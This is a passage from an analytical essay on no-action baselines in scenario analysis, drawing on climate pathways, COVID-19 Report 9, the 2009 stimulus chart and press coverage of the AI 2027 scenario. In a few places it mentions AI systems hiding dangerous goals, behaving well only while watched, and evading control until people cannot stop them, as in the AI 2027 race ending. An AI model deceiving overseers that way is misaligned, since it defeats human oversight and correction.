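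Two well-known climate scientists responded within days. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, was concerned with how others had used the argument. Hausfather had argued in an earlier article that business as usual would probably lead to only about 3°C of warming, and an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* had relied heavily on that article. Mann described the piece as highly dismissive of the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for people to stop saying "business as usual", but thought this alone would be "not very substantive". He had a point, because a new name doesn't tell readers which policies a pathway includes.

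Others defended the pathway itself. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) found that the pathway's total emissions were within 1% of the historical total. They also judged it the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and called its emissions in 2100 "highly plausible". In *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, their employer, Woodwell Climate, presented these findings as a reason to use RCP8.5 to assess the effects of climate change by 2050.

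This defence is reasonable for someone designing a sea wall to last until 2050, who needs to know roughly how much carbon dioxide will be in the air by then. It is weaker if the pathway is used as a baseline for the whole century. Two pathways can have almost the same total emissions today and be far apart by 2100, and RCP8.5 is unusual for the growth it assumes in later decades. By the same test, two lower pathways from the next generation of scenarios matched near-term emissions better than that generation's highest one.

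### Choosing a baseline to suit the decision

Grant and colleagues also recommended dropping the term "business as usual", because every possible future now involves substantial disruption, from either climate policy or climate change. They went on to ask which comparison suits which decision, and distinguished four kinds of reference scenario.

| Reference scenario | What it assumes | What it is good for |
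|---|---|---|
| No-policy baseline | The effects of climate policies up to a start date, and no climate policy afterwards | Measuring what existing policies achieve, or planning where policies may not last |
| Current-policy scenario | Policies already in force or planned, extended into the future | Showing how much more effort a target needs |
| Current-ambition scenario | Governments meet their present targets | Deciding whether to adopt a stricter target |
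| Central mitigation scenario | The world meets a chosen climate target, under middling assumptions | Comparing ways to meet the target, or measuring how far policy falls short |

The no-policy baseline is less extreme than its name suggests. Policies stop, but solar farms built because of past subsidies remain, and solar panels are still as cheap as those subsidies helped make them.

Britain has a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050, so its officials mostly need to compare ways of reaching it. Suppose one plan requires £20 billion more investment than another. Grant and colleagues suggest also comparing both with current policy. If each plan needs about £200 billion more than current policy does, the £20 billion difference looks fairly small. They consider a no-policy baseline inappropriate here because Britain already has climate policies and isn't considering dropping them, so the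 comparison would only exaggerate the size of the task. Similarly, an AI ministry that has decided to license powerful models and is choosing between two schemes has little use for a baseline without licences.

Some governments also define their climate targets relative to a no-policy baseline, which lets them weaken a target without appearing to. Suppose a country promises to emit 20% less than a baseline of 100 million tonnes, which allows it 80 million. If it later revises the baseline to 110 million, the same promise allows 88 million. Nobody can observe the baseline, because the country has climate policies. Grant and colleagues advise governments to move away from such targets. An AI company that promised to cut some risk by half "compared with no safeguards" could weaken its promise in the same way, by raising its estimate of the risk without safeguards.

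Baselines should also allow for technology that would improve without any new policy. The price of solar power can fall in one country because others are building more of it. If modellers ignore this, their no-policy baseline will overestimate pollution, and a target set relative to it will be too easy to meet.

### The climate scenarios of 2026

The new climate scenarios are for CMIP7, the seventh phase of a project in which modelling groups worldwide run the same simulations. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the designers have dropped baselines without any climate policy. The seven scenarios instead cover what happens if governments keep, strengthen or weaken their current policies.

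In the highest scenario, called High, governments roll back their climate policies and emissions are "as high as plausible". Medium assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025, and leaves out national pledges and net-zero targets that governments have not yet backed with legislation. The designers warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely scenario. It is a benchmark for measuring the effect of stronger or weaker policy.

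Using a simple climate model, Hausfather estimates that by 2100 the world would be 3.3°C warmer than before industrialisation in High, and 2.9°C warmer in Medium. The rollback may account for only part of this 0.4°C difference, because High also assumes regional rivalry, while Medium assumes that social and economic trends broadly continue, and different teams used different economic models to produce them. As with the British AI scenarios, the gap is not a good measure of the effect of policy.

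In the same climate model, the highest scenario of the previous generation, SSP5-8.5, reaches 4.7°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions that high "have become implausible", because renewable energy is cheaper, climate policies have emerged and recent emissions have followed a lower path. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and give no probabilities for their scenarios, though they expect people to consider the highest and lowest less likely than those in between.

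Very high temperatures are still worth studying. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* explains that warming could easily exceed 4°C even with the new, lower emissions, if the climate is more sensitive than scientists' best estimate or if warming releases more carbon than they expect. This worst case concerns how the planet responds, so planners can prepare for it without assuming that governments abandon their policies or calling 4°C business as usual.

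The new set also includes a scenario, High-to-Low, that assumes fifty years of inaction instead of a century, which partly answers the objection that people would respond to visible harm. Emissions stay close to those in High until the second half of the century, when governments adopt strong measures and bring net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2100.

Dropping the no-policy baseline means researchers can't use the seven scenarios alone to calculate what climate policy as a whole has achieved. But climate models take so much computing time that the designers could include only a few scenarios, and it makes sense to use that time on futures that could still happen.

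### How a baseline goes out of date

Only part of the fall in the highest scenario, from 4.7°C to 3.3°C, reflects progress. Hausfather compares SSP5-8.5 with the warming expected under current policies, a gap of roughly 1.7°C. He attributes about 0.7°C of that gap to progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been particularly likely. An advocate who credited climate policy with the whole 1.7°C would claim more than twice as much as Hausfather's estimate supports.

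Some of the progress would also survive if the policies that helped produce it ended. Solar power, wind power and batteries are now cheap, so even repealing those policies would not lead to the coal use that RCP8.5 assumed. "No action from now on" therefore means something different in 2026 from what it meant in 2011, when researchers published RCP8.5. The same is likely true of AI. If a company stopped all its safety research tomorrow, its engineers would still know what they had learned.

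The previous climate scenarios used historical data only up to 2015, so several of their projected years had already passed when the IPCC used them in 2021. For the new set, modellers matched emissions to 2023 records and stayed close to current trends until 2025.

AI baselines can go out of date much faster. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, and warned that the path it expected AI to take could change substantially in even one or two months. While it was working on them, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download, so the centre added an ending to its Takeoff scenario in which AI development is spread across more companies and countries. In a press release, *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, it noted that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to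 pass. A baseline written when officials start drafting such a law could describe obsolete technology by the time the law is in force.

Policy has changed too. In 2023, a writer could reasonably have assumed that "no action" meant AI companies would keep training and releasing more powerful models without interruption, and American states would pass no new laws to restrain them. By October 2026, companies had paused some training over safety concerns, one had shelved a planned release, and states had passed new laws. If an analyst used the 2023 baseline to estimate the effect of a new federal law, she would credit that law with what these earlier steps had achieved. She could still use the old baseline to estimate the combined effect of all the steps since 2023, as long as she corrected its assumptions about how quickly AI would improve.

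To update the baseline, the analyst would have to decide which of the new steps will last. A state law stays in force until someone repeals it or a court strikes it down. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, or release the model it had shelved. The Medium climate scenario includes policies that governments had implemented but leaves out promises without legislation behind them. Under the same rule, an AI baseline would include the state laws once they were in force, but not a company's promise to pause again if it found a problem. If the results depended heavily on the pauses, she could publish a second version in which they continued.

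### Advice from epidemic modelling

Runge and colleagues, who reviewed 17 rounds of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, give the most practical advice on designing such comparisons. They recommend starting with the question the scenarios should answer and the people who will use the answer. Both are easy to forget, and even with public reports and internal notes, Runge and colleagues found it hard to reconstruct what some rounds had been for.

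They classed three of the rounds as comparisons between possible decisions. Six tested decisions against something uncertain, such as how quickly immunity would fade. The other eight explored uncertainties alone, mostly to show officials what might be coming. A hospital manager who only wants to know how many nurses she will need may have no use for a no-action baseline.

Once the purpose is clear, modellers should choose the few factors that will differ between scenarios and write down what stays the same. The hub used a standard template for this and gave every team guidelines on how well the vaccine worked. More factors make the scenarios slower to produce and harder to explain. In the fraud example, four things could lower the total, and each might or might not happen, which gives 16 possible baselines. An analyst would do better to publish two or three and explain the choice.

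Runge and colleagues also advise on how far apart the assumptions should be. To show what might be coming, modellers can use the ends of a range that they are 80% to 95% confident contains the true value. They can use more extreme values to prepare for surprises. Where there are no measurements, they can ask experts or the public. The hub used surveys of people's willingness to be vaccinated, and an AI analyst could likewise ask people whether they would ring back before sending money, instead of guessing how cautious they will become.

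Even careful instructions can mean different things to different teams. Runge and colleagues suggest that, if there is time, the teams produce a first set of results, discuss whether any disagreements come from the wording, and then rerun their models. This matters for a phrase as vague as "no action", since one team might keep the bank law while another removes it. Designing a round took the hub 3 to 86 days, so in an emergency modellers may have to settle for a few simple scenarios.

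When modellers update their scenarios, they should record everything that has changed. In 2022, the hub compared plans for offering booster vaccines that autumn, then ran a follow-up round to see whether offering them earlier would help. If new data or an improved model had also changed the results, a reader comparing the two rounds could have mistaken that change for an effect of the earlier boosters. An AI forecaster who revises both her policy assumptions and her estimate of technical progress should show the effect of each separately.

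Runge and colleagues also suggest choosing, where possible, factors that analysts can measure later. An analyst can find out in 2030 whether the bank law was still in force and how many phones had filters. It will be much harder to estimate how many people would have become more cautious if nobody had warned them.

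## How can a baseline be judged after people have acted?

Once people have acted, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. An analyst can still test a baseline indirectly by rerunning the model behind it, looking at places where people acted differently, or measuring each step that was supposed to lead to the harm.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if no one acts. The risk falls in proportion to the share of people who act, and reaches zero if everyone does. Suppose also that the share who act equals the published risk, so that a forecast of 50% persuades half the population. Then:

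actual risk = 50% × (1 − published risk)

Publishing the 50% estimate therefore results in an actual risk of 25%. Publishing it makes it wrong as an overall forecast, but it is still valid as a baseline.

A forecaster who wants her number to be accurate might publish 25% instead. But then only a quarter of people act, and the risk is 37.5%. If she publishes 37.5%, the risk is about 31%. Each attempt gets closer to one third, the only forecast that is still accurate once published, because if a third of people act, the risk is 50% × 2/3, or one third.

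The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback made accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a public forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The published forecast runs along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line from the left edge to the right edge shows the outcome of every possible forecast. If this line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In the example, it slopes down from 50% to zero and crosses the diagonal at one third.

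The proof fails if people's behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose everyone acts if the published risk is at least 30%, and no one acts if it is lower. The actual risk is then 50% after any forecast below 30% and zero after any other, so no single forecast can be correct. Perdomo (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be right on average if she varies her forecast at random. In this example, she could publish 29.9% six times in ten and 30% the other four, and the disaster would happen about 30% of the time.

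Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 argument requires forecasters to know how far people will believe them. If people in the example trust forecasts less, so that only half as many act on any given one, the forecast that comes true is 40%.

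A forecast that comes true may also be the wrong one to publish. In the example, publishing an accurate forecast leaves a risk of 33%, while publishing the inaccurate forecast of 50% leaves only 25%. Perdomo likewise warns that a forecast can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation between them. A public body can avoid choosing between accuracy and safety by publishing conditional forecasts, such as a risk of 50% if no one acts and 25% if half do.

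If the disaster then doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence about whether the baseline was right. A critic might believe that the risk without action was only 10%. When half the people act, the baseline implies a 75% chance of no disaster, and the critic's figure implies a 95% chance. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely should now give the baseline a 44% chance of being the right one. If no one had acted and there had still been no disaster, they should give it 36%.

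### Report 9

In early March 2020, the British government was trying to slow the spread of COVID-19 without stopping it. On 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) estimated how many people would die under this approach, under stricter measures and with no measures. Their paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, is usually called Report 9 because it was the ninth from Imperial College London's COVID-19 team.

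The team adapted a simulation it had built to plan for pandemic influenza. The simulation assigns imaginary people to households, schools and workplaces, and lets the virus pass between those who meet. Early data from China suggested that each infected person would at first infect about 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

The team predicted that if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

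The action scenarios were of two kinds. Mitigation would slow the epidemic, while suppression would reverse its growth and keep cases low until a vaccine arrived. These are the results for Great Britain if each person at first infects 2.4 others:

| Scenario | Deaths | Peak need for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine, and over-70s keep their distance | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
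| Suppression: the sick isolate, their households quarantine, and everyone keeps their distance | 85,000–98,000 | About twice capacity |
| Suppression, with schools and universities also closed | 8,700–39,000 | Within capacity |

The suppression figures cover two years and depend on how many patients are entering intensive care when the government orders people to keep their distance. Deaths under suppression ranged from 5,600 to 120,000 across all the versions the team tried, including more and less contagious forms of the virus.

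More action didn't always save more lives. The mitigation measures in the table cut deaths by about half, but the same measures plus three months of school closures cut them by only about 30%. Fewer people would have been immune when the measures ended, leaving room for a second wave.

Ferguson and colleagues called the conditions of their baseline "unlikely" because they expected people to change their behaviour significantly even without government orders. The baseline left out action by both the government and the public. The team did not model the more plausible case in which the government did nothing but people protected themselves.

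### Did Ferguson backtrack?

On 25 March, with Britain now in lockdown, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably not exceed 20,000. Two American outlets, the *Daily Wire* and the *Federalist*, reported this as a retreat from his earlier predictions. Sullum (2020), in *No, British Epidemiologist Neil Ferguson Has Not 'Drastically Downgraded' His Worst-Case Projection*, replied that nothing had been retracted. The critics had compared a baseline with an action scenario. (Sullum himself called the baseline a worst case, and gave it as 550,000, the result for a more contagious virus.)

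Ferguson had changed one estimate, but in a direction that implied more deaths. He now thought that each infected person at first infected about three others. In Report 9, the estimated deaths if no one acted rose from 410,000 when each person infected two others to 550,000 when each infected 2.6. Sullum argued that faster spread also meant more undetected infections, and so a lower death rate among the infected. Ferguson said his estimates of how deadly the virus was had not changed.

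The critics would have done better to question the forecast of 20,000 deaths, which assumed a lockdown, because Britain did lock down. *Direct and Indirect Impacts of COVID-19 on Excess Deaths and Morbidity* (2020), by the Department of Health and Social Care and three other official bodies, reports that England alone had registered up to 50,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of September. Timing may explain part of the error. Ferguson told the committee that the epidemic was growing faster than the Chinese data had suggested, which made each day of delay more harmful.

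### Was the 510,000 a fantasy?

The law professor David Campbell and the economist Kevin Dowd made a more serious charge in *The fantasy prediction of 510,000 deaths* (The Spectator Australia, 2021). They argued that the headline figure described an event with no chance of happening, because once people knew that a dangerous disease was spreading, many would have avoided others and the government would have taken at least some measures. They thought it was extremely misleading to call such a scenario merely "unlikely", and that Report 9's label "do nothing" was worse.

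They were right about the "do nothing" label. A reader who sees it on a chart will probably think of a passive government, not of a public that carries on as usual while hundreds of thousands die. Report 9 stated both conditions in its text, but the number reached more people than the text did.

Campbell and Dowd also called the figure of 510,000 deaths a logical mistake. That objection is less convincing, because even an impossible baseline can be useful for measurement. The case for suppression also didn't depend on that figure. Ferguson and colleagues argued that even the best mitigation policy would lead to about 250,000 deaths and overwhelm hospitals. But that estimate has a similar weakness, because its listed assumptions don't include any extra voluntary caution.

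The omission matters most when someone uses the baseline to measure what the government achieved, because the government would then also get credit for people's own caution, as with the licensing law in the fraud example. Campbell and Dowd concluded that the lockdown was a disastrous overreaction. To show this, they would have needed their own estimate of deaths under voluntary caution, and they gave none.

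By December 2020, the British government had replaced its earlier "unmitigated" comparison, which the Department of Health and Social Care and its co-authors called out of date. In the new scenario, three months of little or no government intervention would lead to 97,000 more deaths directly from COVID-19 in England. The department and its co-authors described this as epidemiologically possible but not a plausible future, and warned that other versions could be better or worse, depending on how people behaved. They couldn't estimate the economic effects because they didn't know how far people would keep their distance voluntarily, though they expected people to do so more when cases were high.

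Campbell and Dowd thought that people had taken an impossible scenario too seriously, whereas Ferguson feared that officials had not taken a realistic death rate seriously enough. In his *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he told Britain's COVID-19 inquiry that government advisers had adopted his group's estimate of the death rate as their "reasonable worst case". People regard a worst case as unlikely almost by definition, so this label may have helped to delay action. He added that officials and advisers had rarely compared the costs of action and inaction systematically.

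### Rerunning the model

Researchers can check a model by running it again, but what they learn depends on the inputs. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released the files needed to reproduce Report 9's results, and a team led from Cambridge confirmed that the code worked. This rules out some mistakes in the calculation but doesn't show that the assumptions were true.

For *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), a University of Edinburgh team independently ran Imperial's model with data available in March to find out what policymakers could have known when they chose a lockdown. According to Scheuber and van Elsland, writing for Imperial, the team found that none of the proposed mitigation strategies would have brought deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccination programme. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *Shutting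 schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*, surprised many people, but Report 9's mitigation results had already suggested the same.

Graeme Ackland, who led the Edinburgh study, called Imperial's model "remarkably accurate" with hindsight. He noted that infections had fallen during the lockdown and later risen again, as predicted. This is good evidence for the model's predictions of what happens when people act and then stop. It supports the baseline of 510,000 deaths only indirectly, because there was never a time when both the public and the government did nothing.

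A fuller test would put people's actual actions, including voluntary ones, into the model and check whether it reproduces the deaths that occurred. If it does, the analyst can remove those actions and calculate a new baseline. In the example of the 50% risk, suppose that half the people act in each of many similar cases, and that the disaster happens in 25% of the cases. If acting works as well as the forecaster assumed, it halved the risk, and the baseline is 50%. But if acting is only half as effective, it reduced the risk by a quarter, and the baseline is 33%. The same outcomes fit both figures, so the analyst needs separate evidence of how well the action works.

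In another study, Imperial researchers made this kind of backward calculation for Europe. Wighton reports in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* that they used deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 to infer how fast the virus had been spreading. They then compared the recorded deaths with those their model predicted without measures such as lockdowns. They described the difference, about 3.1 million, as deaths averted by the measures.

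The weakness is again voluntary behaviour. If people would have stayed at home out of fear anyway, some of the 3.1 million averted deaths should be credited to their own caution and not to their governments. Even modest caution can make a large difference. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to 729 new cases in the sixth round of infection, about six weeks later. If people reduce their contacts by a third, so that each infects only two others, that round has 64 new cases. The gap narrows later, as immunity builds up in the faster epidemic, so a count of averted deaths that stops on 4 May would include many that were only postponed.

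### Comparing places that acted differently

Sweden's restrictions were milder than most of Europe's, and the country relied heavily on voluntary distancing. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* (Olofsson, 2025) describes how a group of Swedish researchers adapted Imperial's model to their country. In April 2020, they predicted 96,000 deaths by 1 July unless Sweden quickly imposed a lockdown, and 40,000 if it did.

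Sweden did not impose a lockdown, and recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths by that date. The prediction was for what would happen without a lockdown, and it was at least 16 times too high. The warning can't have prevented those deaths by persuading the government to act, because the government did not take the step the researchers had called for. Even their figure for deaths with a lockdown was more than six times the actual toll, so overestimating the effect of a lockdown can't fully explain the error. They probably also underestimated what people would do without one, or misjudged how the virus spread.

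The Swedish Public Health Agency had rejected such models at the time. One official told Olofsson that the modellers seemed to have chosen the more extreme values for their assumptions. The agency's own trial runs had also predicted a much larger outbreak than the data from Wuhan and northern Italy suggested.

The comparison with Sweden suggests that milder rules and voluntary caution can prevent a great many deaths, and Report 9's baseline included neither. It doesn't show that the figure of 510,000 was equally exaggerated, because people in Sweden did act, and the country may have differed from Britain in when the virus arrived or how often people met.

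### Testing the mechanism

The separate steps in a baseline are often easier to check than its final number. In March 2020, researchers at Oxford suggested that half of Britain might already have caught the virus. If they were right, the virus was far less deadly than Imperial had assumed, and 510,000 deaths were impossible. Sullum reports that Ferguson rejected the idea because it did not fit the results of comprehensive testing in Italian villages and on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*. Those results did not depend on what Britain did next.

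The Swedish agency's forecast could be checked in a similar way. It estimated that 26% of the Stockholm region's residents would have been infected by 1 May, based on a survey of 707 people in Stockholm, 18 of whom tested positive. Later in May, reporters asked the state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, about a survey of hospital staff in which only 15% showed signs of a current or past infection. He replied that antibodies take about three weeks to develop, so the two figures were not far apart. A repeat survey three weeks later could test his explanation.

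Other steps are harder to test. In *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020) praised the detail of Imperial's model, but found its representation of who meets whom relatively simple and its treatment of the various measures often unclear. Assumptions about how people would behave if the government did nothing are even harder to test, because governments rarely go long without acting.

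### A baseline that was too optimistic

Baselines can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economists advising the incoming Obama administration, published a chart whose baseline was too low. It projected that US unemployment would peak at about 9% without a large package of government spending and tax cuts, and at about 8% with it.

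Congress passed the stimulus, and unemployment reached 10% that October. This was worse than the no-action baseline, and opponents used the chart for years as proof that the stimulus had failed.

The chart alone can't show whether the stimulus made unemployment worse or the economy was already weaker than Romer and Bernstein had thought, making both lines too low. The timing favours the second explanation. Unemployment was already above 8% in February 2009, the month the president signed the law, before the money could have had much effect. Output had also been shrinking much faster in late 2008 than the first official figures showed.

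A baseline can be wrong without making the estimated benefit of acting wrong. Romer and Bernstein predicted that unemployment at the end of 2010 would be 8.8% without the stimulus and 7% with it. If both figures were too low by the same amount, the estimated reduction of 1.8 points would still be correct. To find out whether the stimulus lowered unemployment by that much, economists need other evidence, such as comparisons of states that received different amounts of money.

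The chart would have been less vulnerable if each line had been a wide band. Because it showed only two thin lines, readers could easily take the upper one as a limit that unemployment would not cross if the policy worked.

### What happens to trust?

A sound baseline can still leave the public feeling misled, though the evidence on this is mostly indirect. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments about COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty in projections could raise support for science-based policies, but that later reversals could weaken this effect or even reduce trust in scientists. Emphasising uncertainty could also reduce trust in some contexts.

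These experiments measured trust and support, not comprehension, and they concerned projections that had changed. Ferguson's baseline and action scenario only looked like an old prediction and a new one. An explanation might repair trust in such a case because he had not reversed his prediction, but Kreps and Kriner did not test this.

In *Why near-miss events can decrease an individual's protective response to hurricanes* (2011), Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people were less likely to buy flood insurance after reading about earlier storms that, by luck, had caused no damage. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, reading about near misses also made people less willing to evacuate, even though they were told the probability of damage.

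Participants in the hurricane studies treated good luck as a sign of safety. People may make a similar mistake when effort prevents a disaster, and conclude that the effort was unnecessary. But unlike luck, a vaccination campaign or a strengthened flood wall leaves evidence that people can see. The studies measured decisions about protection, so they can't show whether people would misunderstand a no-action baseline after a successful campaign.

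### What can be checked early in an AI baseline?

With AI, some of the steps that lead to harm can be tested before anyone takes the action that the baseline leaves out. In the power grid example, the risk of an attack over ten years is 40% if no one acts. The analyst might have reached this figure by giving AI an 80% chance of becoming able to break into the grid's controls, and a 50% chance that a crippling attack would follow if it did. Engineers can test the first step on an isolated copy of the controls. If an AI system succeeds in the first year, that step is certain, and the baseline rises to 50%. If AI systems keep failing for years, the analyst should lower the baseline.

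The second step is harder to check. Once the test succeeds, grid operators will probably start repairing the weaknesses it revealed, and nobody will find out how often criminals would have attacked an undefended grid. The analyst should therefore publish her revised baseline before the operators respond. If she waits, she will also have to estimate the effect of their repairs.

| Part of an AI baseline | Can analysts check it early? | How |
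|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | Yes, until someone deliberately slows it | Compare dated predictions with test results |
| What AI systems can do | Yes | Run trials on isolated copies of real systems |
| How weak current defences are | Yes, until operators improve them | Inspect them and simulate attacks |
| How people would react unprompted | Partly | Use surveys and reactions to small incidents |
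| Whether AI systems have hidden goals | Partly | Test them, though some may behave well only while watched |
| Whether disaster would follow if no one acted | No | Estimate it from the other parts |

The AI Futures Project claims that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by two governments. That claim is fairly easy to check. If neither acts, anyone can compare the speed of AI progress before 2030 with what the claim requires. The race ending of *AI 2027* is harder to check because it depends on an AI system hiding its goals until people can no longer stop it.

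A clean test result would still be evidence against such a story, but its strength depends on the test. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has dangerous hidden goals, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test catches 60% of such systems, a clean result lowers her estimate to 29%. If it catches only 10%, her estimate falls only to 47%.

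## How have audiences read AI scenarios so far?

There is little evidence on how audiences read AI scenarios, and most of it concerns opinion rather than comprehension. The best-designed study randomly assigned short readings to AI experts and recorded how far they agreed with various statements before and after. A survey at a Harvard book talk compared the audience's answers before and after the event, without a control group. Press coverage is weaker evidence still, because a handful of articles is not a representative sample and journalists may read a scenario differently from the public. But the articles do show what a journalist took a scenario to claim, while the study and the survey don't show how anyone interpreted one.

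### The date in the title

The AI Futures Project described *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures". It compared predicting AI's course to predicting how a third world war would go, and planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten's post *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the writers asked whether the group really thought things would move so fast, and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median estimate for the explosion in AI capability had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. They kept the earlier date because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

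The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive later, and her median is the end of 2029. If she then moves her median to the end of 2030, she has delayed her forecast by one year. A journalist who compares the new median with the old most likely year will report a delay of three years.

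Readers of AI 2027 paid more attention to the date than its writers had expected. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the writers, said he thought the title was partly responsible, and that some people focused on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the group's median. He was still glad that many readers had come to believe powerful AI could arrive quickly. He also thought people who had entered AI safety because of the scenario probably understood the danger more clearly than they would have otherwise. These are an insider's impressions of unusually interested readers, so they are poor evidence about the general public.

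MIRI's response to *AI 2027* predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, because a story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves out the unlikely events that keep happening in reality, and more of these slow AI down than speed it up. The response blamed the expected backlash largely on people not being "prediction-literate", but its writer also wished that the group behind the scenario had warned readers more visibly than in places such as a footnote.

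The writer listed firm regulation as one possible cause of delay. If new laws caused a delay, readers who blamed the forecasters for it would repeat the mistake of Ferguson's critics, who overlooked the effect of the lockdown.

### Did the press keep the conditions?

In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project had published a new forecasting model, several outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected to articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027, some compared its old most likely year with new figures based on medians, and some attributed forecasts based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo.

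The group accepted part of the blame for the confusion over medians because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. Readers confused the two men even though, as Lifland told AXRP, the website labeled the figures as his right next to the graphs. The group has since made Kokotajlo's figures the default.

According to the group's own records, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. TechCentral.ie instead reported that the group had expected AI to code autonomously in 2027 and now expected this in the early 2030s. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* acknowledged the scenario's uncertainty but called 2027 its "central estimate", a term that fits a median better than a most likely year.

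Headlines were less accurate than the articles beneath them. *Inc* told readers that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End", which implied that the end was certain and only the date was in doubt. The article itself described the probability of human extinction as a matter of debate among experts.

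These mistakes concern dates and confidence, not whether anyone acts. Treating *AI 2027* as a prediction is not itself a misreading, because the group that wrote it wanted it to predict accurately. The scenario is therefore a poor test of whether audiences understand no-action baselines.

Some journalists presented *AI 2027* as conditional. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described a scenario of "unchecked AI development". Semafor's *View* called it a prediction of what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked: "Humanity doesn't make it". Both descriptions make *AI 2027* sound like a no-action baseline. Someone who knew the story only from these articles would probably think nobody had tried to stop the disaster, but in the race ending people try and fail.

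*Semafor* also left out the ending in which humans survive. Lifland told AXRP that the group wrote two endings partly because it feared a single ending would make it look more confident than it was. The Croatian news site tportal, in *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, kept both bad outcomes that the group emphasises, extinction and the concentration of power, and wrote that the race "could" end in one of them.

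The blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) describes AI 2027 as one possible scenario among many, and not necessarily a hard prediction. But the post misleadingly calls AI 2027 a "sci-fi worst-case scenario", when the group behind it wrote the race ending as the most plausible path. The blogger was less distracted by the date than many journalists, and asked whether adding 20 years to the story would make anyone feel much better.

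The AI Futures Project picked out several of these articles because they contained errors, so the articles can't show how common such errors were. They also don't show what readers concluded. Readers may have seen only the *Inc* headline and dismissed it as an exaggeration, or read a careful article and remembered only the year.

### Was *AI 2040* read as a recommendation?

The AI Futures Project stated its purpose more plainly the second time, announcing Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". A contributor to the scenario called it a "wish list" in *Introducing Plan A*.

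Journalists mostly presented Plan A as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a proposal and a "prescription", and described *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes". Semafor wrote that the group was advocating cooperation between the United States and China, and tportal contrasted its proposals with the earlier warning. ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, stressed in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* that Plan A was a policy recommendation in the form of a scenario, not a forecast.

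In *AI 2040: Super-KI unter Weltaufsicht*, the small German site F-News told readers that Plan A described what should happen, not what probably would. It still found *AI 2040* unconvincing as a forecast, because too many conditions had to hold at once. But that being unlikely doesn't make the recommendation wrong, just as a doctor's advice to stop smoking can be right even if most patients ignore it.

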